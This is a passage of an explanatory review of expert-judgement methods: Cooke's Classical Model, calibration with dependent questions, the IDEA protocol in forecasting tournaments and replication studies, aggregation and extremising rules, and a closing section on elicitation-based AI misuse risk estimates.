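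The choice of formula mattered far more than the size of the panel. Cooke and colleagues had already compared ways of getting a single number from the 49 panels. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave 1.46 times the error of taking the median of the equally weighted linear pool, and 1.65 times the error of taking the median of a performance-weighted pool, though the second figure is in-sample. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their medians averaged 533, while the medians of both pools were close to the true value of 200. In an equally weighted pool of 48 people, each expert contributes only one forty-eighth of the probability, however large their answer is.

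In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) adds simulations of fat-tailed errors and concludes that analysts should combine experts' probability distributions, not their point estimates. With distributions, Cooke finds that larger numbers and more diversity both improve a panel's statistical accuracy. This conclusion counts against the quantile averaging that IDEA often uses, which includes a simple average of best estimates. Discussion can reduce the danger of averaging by correcting a wild answer first, as it did with the starfish question on the Great Barrier Reef.

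### When calibration questions share the same surprise

The Classical Model's score treats every calibration question as a separate piece of evidence. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows why this is a problem when the questions are related. One panel on political violence estimated the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. If an unforeseeable worldwide surge had pushed all eight numbers above the experts' intervals, the model would have counted one error as eight misses.

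Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts, about 5% of whom should fail a test at the 5% level. But 25% failed with 20 strongly related questions, and 68% failed with 100. More questions of this kind make the problem worse because they increase the model's confidence while adding little information.

The simplest correction divides the number of questions by a "design effect", which measures how much the questions overlap, and uses the result in place of *N* in the statistical accuracy formula. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, 18 as much as 13, and 20 as much as 11. These estimates depend on how the analyst describes the relationships between questions, and for the 21-question study they ranged from 8 to 15.

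The panels still scored poorly after the correction. In the political violence study, all 15 experts who had answered every question scored below 0.001 before it, and only one came close to 0.05 afterwards. But the correction could matter for the weights. If the design effect were 2 in each of 45 published studies, more than 5% of the weight would move between experts in 44% of them, though the expert with the most weight would change in only 9%.

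Calleo also tested the weights on new questions in simulation, using panels of eight experts and 20 calibration questions. The measure was a standard score for quantile forecasts divided by the score for equal weights, so values below 1 are better than equal weights. Optimised weights, which exclude experts below a chosen cut-off, scored between 0.94 and 1.01. Unoptimised weights, which give every expert some weight in proportion to their score, did clearly better, at 0.81 to 0.87. Optimisation put nearly all the weight on one or two experts, while the unoptimised weights spread it over the equivalent of about three to five. Correcting for related questions did not improve the forecasts and sometimes made them slightly worse.

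The simulated experts may not resemble real ones, but there is some support from the professional panels. Cooke and colleagues compared the errors of single-number forecasts in-sample and found that unoptimised weights were one of the two best rules. Which of the two came first depended on how heavily large errors were counted. Colson and Cooke's cross-validation used only optimised weights, so it doesn't show whether unoptimised weights would have done better on held-out questions. It also averaged over every possible split of a given size, whether or not related questions ended up on the same side. Calleo points out that related questions share the same surprise, so if they fall on both sides of the split, an expert who happened to guess it looks good in both. Keeping related questions together would be a fairer test.

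Performance weights should help most when experts differ greatly in quality, and a test with language models as the experts fits this expectation. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, weighted models by a logarithmic score on calibration questions, which is simpler than the Classical Model's score. On a hard multiple-choice benchmark, compared with equal averaging, the weights raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.0% in a panel of three similar models and from 83.8% to 87.8% in a mixed panel of seven. However, the best model in the mixed panel scored 88.0% alone.

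## Forecasting events: discussion, past performance and 21 ways to combine probabilities

The evidence from Cooke's panels concerns quantities, such as the number of beef samples that tested positive for salmonella. Many decisions depend instead on whether an event will happen, and each expert then gives a single probability. The Melbourne researchers tested the IDEA protocol on such questions in a forecasting tournament that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity ran from 2011 to 2015.

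Five university-based teams forecast hundreds of political, economic and military events, usually less than a year ahead. One question asked whether the Turkish government would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. The Good Judgment Project won. Hanea and Nane (2019) mention in *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* that the Melbourne researchers belonged to the team that came second, which had only a fraction as many participants as the winner. They kept collecting forecasts with their own resources after the contest had a winner.

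Over the four years, 150 people answered at least one question in an IDEA group, and together they covered 155 questions. The participants ranged from self-taught individuals to intelligence analysts. A group usually had about ten members, who worked by email at first and later through a website. Turnover was high, and only eight people took part in all four years.

Hanea and colleagues (2017) report that IDEA did well compared with an equally weighted linear pool and with a prediction market, in which people trade contracts on an event and the price is used as its probability. The IDEA groups also averaged their members' answers with equal weights, so the comparison with the pool mainly tests the discussion and the second round of estimates rather than the weighting. Some of the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers warn that the study may have been too small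 to detect important effects.

### What discussion changed

The Melbourne researchers used the tournament to test the concern that discussion makes experts' errors more alike. They calculated the correlation between forecasts within each group before and after discussion, taking the outcomes into account because good forecasters agree partly by all being close to the truth. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* reports that the loss of independence was "relatively modest" and that better group accuracy made up for it.

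In the 2018 study by Hanea and colleagues, most individual participants had a better average Brier score after discussion than before, so their changes of mind mostly moved them towards what actually happened. Among people who had answered at least four questions, about three quarters improved. This gain was more consistent than in the Great Barrier Reef study, where a group's average moved closer to the truth only slightly more than half the time. But the tournament had no control group that answered twice without talking, so some or all of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again.

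Among people who had answered at least 20 questions on the website, those who wrote more comments had clearly better Brier scores, as did those who shared or viewed more news articles and other resources. Hanea and colleagues take this as evidence that discussion helps. The same pattern would appear if conscientious people both researched their forecasts carefully and posted more, in which case the posting itself may have contributed little.

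Participants also became more confident and gave narrower intervals in the second round. This does not indicate greater knowledge, because none of the correlations between interval width and accuracy or calibration was significant in an ordinary two-sided test. People who were more active in the discussion did not give narrower intervals either. Hanea and colleagues suggest that participants may have narrowed their intervals simply because they saw everyone else's.

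### Groups of past top performers

From the third year, the researchers put the people with the best Brier scores from the previous year into "super-groups". These groups were the same size as the others, and their members did not know that they were special. A super-group had the best average score of any group in both 2013–14 and 2014–15, although the lead in 2013–14 was not statistically significant. The result is still out-of-sample, because the researchers chose the members before the new events occurred. The Good Judgment Project also obtained similar results with far more people.

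Only 2013–14 produced enough data for the Classical Model's weights. The researchers applied them to one super-group and compared the result with the same group's simple average. The weighted forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference was again not significant, and the test was in-sample. It was also a hard test for the weights, because everyone in the group had already done well.

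### Why event probabilities need so many calibration questions

On Cooke's panels, a dozen or so calibration questions were enough to produce useful weights. Event probabilities require far more questions, because a single outcome is weak evidence of an expert's calibration. An expert who gives an event a 70% chance may be perfectly calibrated even if it doesn't happen.

To apply the Classical Model to events, the analyst sorts an expert's forecasts into ten bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and compares the share of events that happened in each bin with the bin's midpoint. The p-value again comes from a chi-square distribution, which is a good approximation only when every bin has enough forecasts. Hanea and Nane cite a rule of thumb that *np* and *n*(1 − *p*) should both be at least 4, where *n* is the number of forecasts in a bin and *p* is its midpoint. The lowest bin, with a midpoint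 of 0.05, therefore needs 80 forecasts. The minimums for all ten bins add up to 288, which is enough only if the expert's forecasts happen to fall into the bins in exactly those proportions.

No tournament participant came close, and only 39 of the 150 answered even 25 questions. With so few answers, the score depends heavily on technical choices. For one participant who answered 75 questions, Hanea and Nane calculated calibration in three ways and got 0.55, 0.77 and 0.18. The 0.18 comes from a new score they designed to work with fewer questions. It compares the total number of events that happened with the total that the forecasts implied, so overestimates in one bin can cancel out underestimates in another. It was also unstable for experts with high scores, and Hanea and Nane say it needs more work.

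### Substitutes for a track record

If calibration questions are too expensive, analysts might be able to recognise good forecasters by how they behave. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, which Burgman did not co-author. They compared 21 rules for combining probabilities. Five were averages, including the simple average and the median, and two were Bayesian models. The other 14 were linear pools that gave more weight to people who showed some supposed sign of skill.

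One group of rules gave more weight to experts who gave narrow intervals, or intervals narrower than they usually gave. Another rule gave more weight to people who changed their estimates after discussion, because earlier studies had found that such changes were often improvements. Others gave more weight to people who wrote longer comments, listed more distinct reasons, scored well on a quiz about statistics and research methods, or used precise figures such as 0.63 instead of round ones.

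The researchers tried the rules on three datasets. Two came from the tournament: the IDEA groups' forecasts, and random sets of ten forecasts per question from the Good Judgment Project. The third came from repliCATS, a Melbourne project that uses IDEA to predict whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences will replicate. A finding replicates if a new study finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The project's pilot was a two-day workshop in 2019 on 25 findings that other researchers had already tried to replicate. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes the participants as five groups of five people with relevant expertise, mostly postgraduates or early-career researchers.

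| Dataset | People | Events or findings | Share that happened or replicated | Rules compared | Brier scores, best to worst rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication pilot | 25 | 25 | 52% | 15 | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| IDEA tournament groups | 150 | 155 | 19% | 15 | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| Good Judgment Project | 4,844 | 304 | 26% | 6 | 0.06 to 0.08 |

The six remaining rules needed information, such as quiz scores, that only the replication workshop had collected. Hanea and colleagues say their Brier scores run from 0 to 1, a scale on which a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. But the formula they print adds the errors for both outcomes, as in the 2018 study, and gives scores from 0 to 2. If they used that formula, the scores in the table should be halved to fit the 0 to 1 scale, which would not change the order of the rules.

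The differences between rules were small, and the researchers call none of them significant. All the rules did much better than a constant forecast of 0.5, but that is easy to beat when few events happen. Giving every event in the IDEA tournament data a probability of 0.19, the share that happened, would have scored about 0.15.

The simple average was often among the worst rules, and the median was little better. Hanea and colleagues take the median's poor results as some evidence that outliers can contain valuable information. They suggest that someone who keeps an unusual estimate after an IDEA discussion may have a good reason. Such estimates have little effect on the median. The median did slightly better than the simple average in the Good Judgment Project data, which did not come from the IDEA protocol.

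On the replication findings, four of the five rules with the best Brier scores used interval widths in some way. This is surprising because confident people in the tournament were not reliably more accurate. People may know which of their own forecasts are more certain, even if their general level of confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Another possible explanation is that probabilities near 0 or 1 leave less room for a wide interval, so favouring narrow intervals may also favour extreme forecasts, which did well on these data.

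Other signs of skill were less useful. Weighting people by the number and variety of their reasons gave poor Brier scores, possibly because participants talked face to face and did not write everything down. The rule that rewarded changes of mind came first on one measure for the replication findings but was among the worst on the others. Hanea and colleagues conclude that the results may not justify asking experts for extra information such as quiz answers. The researchers also based some of the rules on patterns they had noticed in the replication data, where people with more reasons and more extreme estimates were more accurate. They then tested those rules on the same data, which gave the rules an unfair advantage.

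### Making the average more extreme

An extremised average was usually the best rule. It moves the simple average of the experts' probabilities away from 0.5, towards 0 or 1.

The reason for this is that experts often have different evidence. Suppose several people each give an event a 70% chance, each for a different reason. Someone who knew all their reasons might give it 90%, but the average stays at 70%. Averages of well-calibrated forecasts therefore tend to be underconfident. The argument is weaker after an IDEA discussion, because people have already shared much of their evidence.

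Hanea and colleagues extremised the average with the cumulative distribution function of a Beta distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For the replication findings they used Beta(7,7), which turns an average of *x* into

*F*(*x*) = Σ C(13, *k*) *x*ᵏ (1 − *x*)¹³⁻ᵏ

where C(13, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 13 and the sum runs from *k* = 7 to 13. This is the probability of getting at least seven heads in 13 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *x*. An average of 0.5 stays where it is, 0.6 becomes about 0.77 and 0.7 becomes about 0.94. Averages below 0.5 move towards 0 in the same way.

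| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Extremised to 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Extremised to 0.94 | 0.004 | 0.88 |

Extremising an average forecast of 0.7 improves the score by about 0.09 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.39 if it doesn't. Extremising improves scores in the long run only if the true frequency of such events is closer to the new forecast than to the old one. For this to hold, events with an average forecast of 0.7 would have to happen more than 82% of the time, and events with an average of 0.6 more than 69% of the time.

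That was reasonable for these datasets, because the simple average was on the correct side of 0.5 for more than 84% of the events or findings in each. Hanea and colleagues warn that extremising will do badly where experts are less often right. They also chose the curve for each dataset to perform best on outcomes they already knew. An analyst making real forecasts doesn't know the outcomes yet, and has to use a curve from similar past questions.

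Two of the four measures in the comparison are also of little use for judging extremising. Informativeness rewards any forecast for being far from 0.5, whether or not it is right. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened has a higher forecast than one that did not. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, which the Beta curve leaves unchanged, so the extremised average must have the same AUC as the simple average. The remaining evidence comes from the Brier score and calibration. On calibration, the extremised average was among the best rules for both tournament datasets and among the worst for the replication findings.

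### Forecasts tested on new replications

The pilot was preparation for a much larger programme called SCORE, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded to assess the credibility of published research. According to *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the resulting dataset, IDEA groups later assessed 4,000 published claims, and the researchers combined their judgements in 38 ways. They used the Beta(7,7) curve from the pilot for claims whose outcomes nobody yet knew.

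Other researchers have since tried to replicate some of these findings. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 49% of 164 papers replicated by the most common criterion. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the forecasts with 37 independent replications. The repliCATS forecasts had a median AUC of 0.76 and were on the correct side in 68% of cases (range 59% to 78%). Replication Markets, a separate project using surveys and prediction markets, had the same median AUC and was correct in 73% of cases.

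These forecasts are informative, but they are clearly less accurate than the pilot's. With a hit rate of 68%, extremising is much riskier. The overall rate alone doesn't determine whether extremising would help, because groups are usually right more often when their average is far from 0.5. But a curve chosen on 25 pilot findings may well be too steep for the new ones.

A separate study of 100 claims from COVID-19 preprints, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science*, tested forecasts against 29 new replications. After interacting with their peers, beginners changed their estimates significantly more than experienced participants did. The experienced participants' average accuracy after interaction was only 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.61).

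The rules are now easy to apply. Gould, Gray and colleagues (2026) present *aggreCAT*, a free package for the programming language R that contains 29 methods, including averages, performance weights and Bayesian models. It can also score the combined forecasts once the outcomes are known. With so many rules, one will usually look good on a small dataset by luck, so analysts need to choose a rule before they know the outcomes.

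### Estimating risks from AI misuse

Researchers have recently begun to use IDEA for events that are even harder to score. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a study in which cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware successfully with help from a language model. The researchers showed the experts the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests, then repeated the question with harder tasks. This linked a model's test results to the probability of a successful attack. The researchers combined the experts' estimates mathematically.

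*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the protocol to whole models of cyberattacks, with a convenience sample of nine cybersecurity experts. Hemming and colleagues suggest slightly more, 10 to 20 people. The model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses alone had ten risk factors, each with five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to give 50 best estimates, with bounds and reasons for each.

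*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out a similar procedure in four steps, none of which involves calibration questions. Without them, the analysts cannot weight the experts by performance or check whether the panel is overconfident. The target questions can't serve as calibration questions, because nobody can observe how often criminals would succeed with a hypothetical model. Analysts could test the experts on related facts, such as cybercrime figures that are about to be published, but this would add to an already long list of questions.

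*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few people understand both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur, and that consulting them is expensive. Participants were keen to find out whether language models could replace human experts in these exercises, though some worried that the approach is new and has little evidence behind it. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares human and AI forecasters, does not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.
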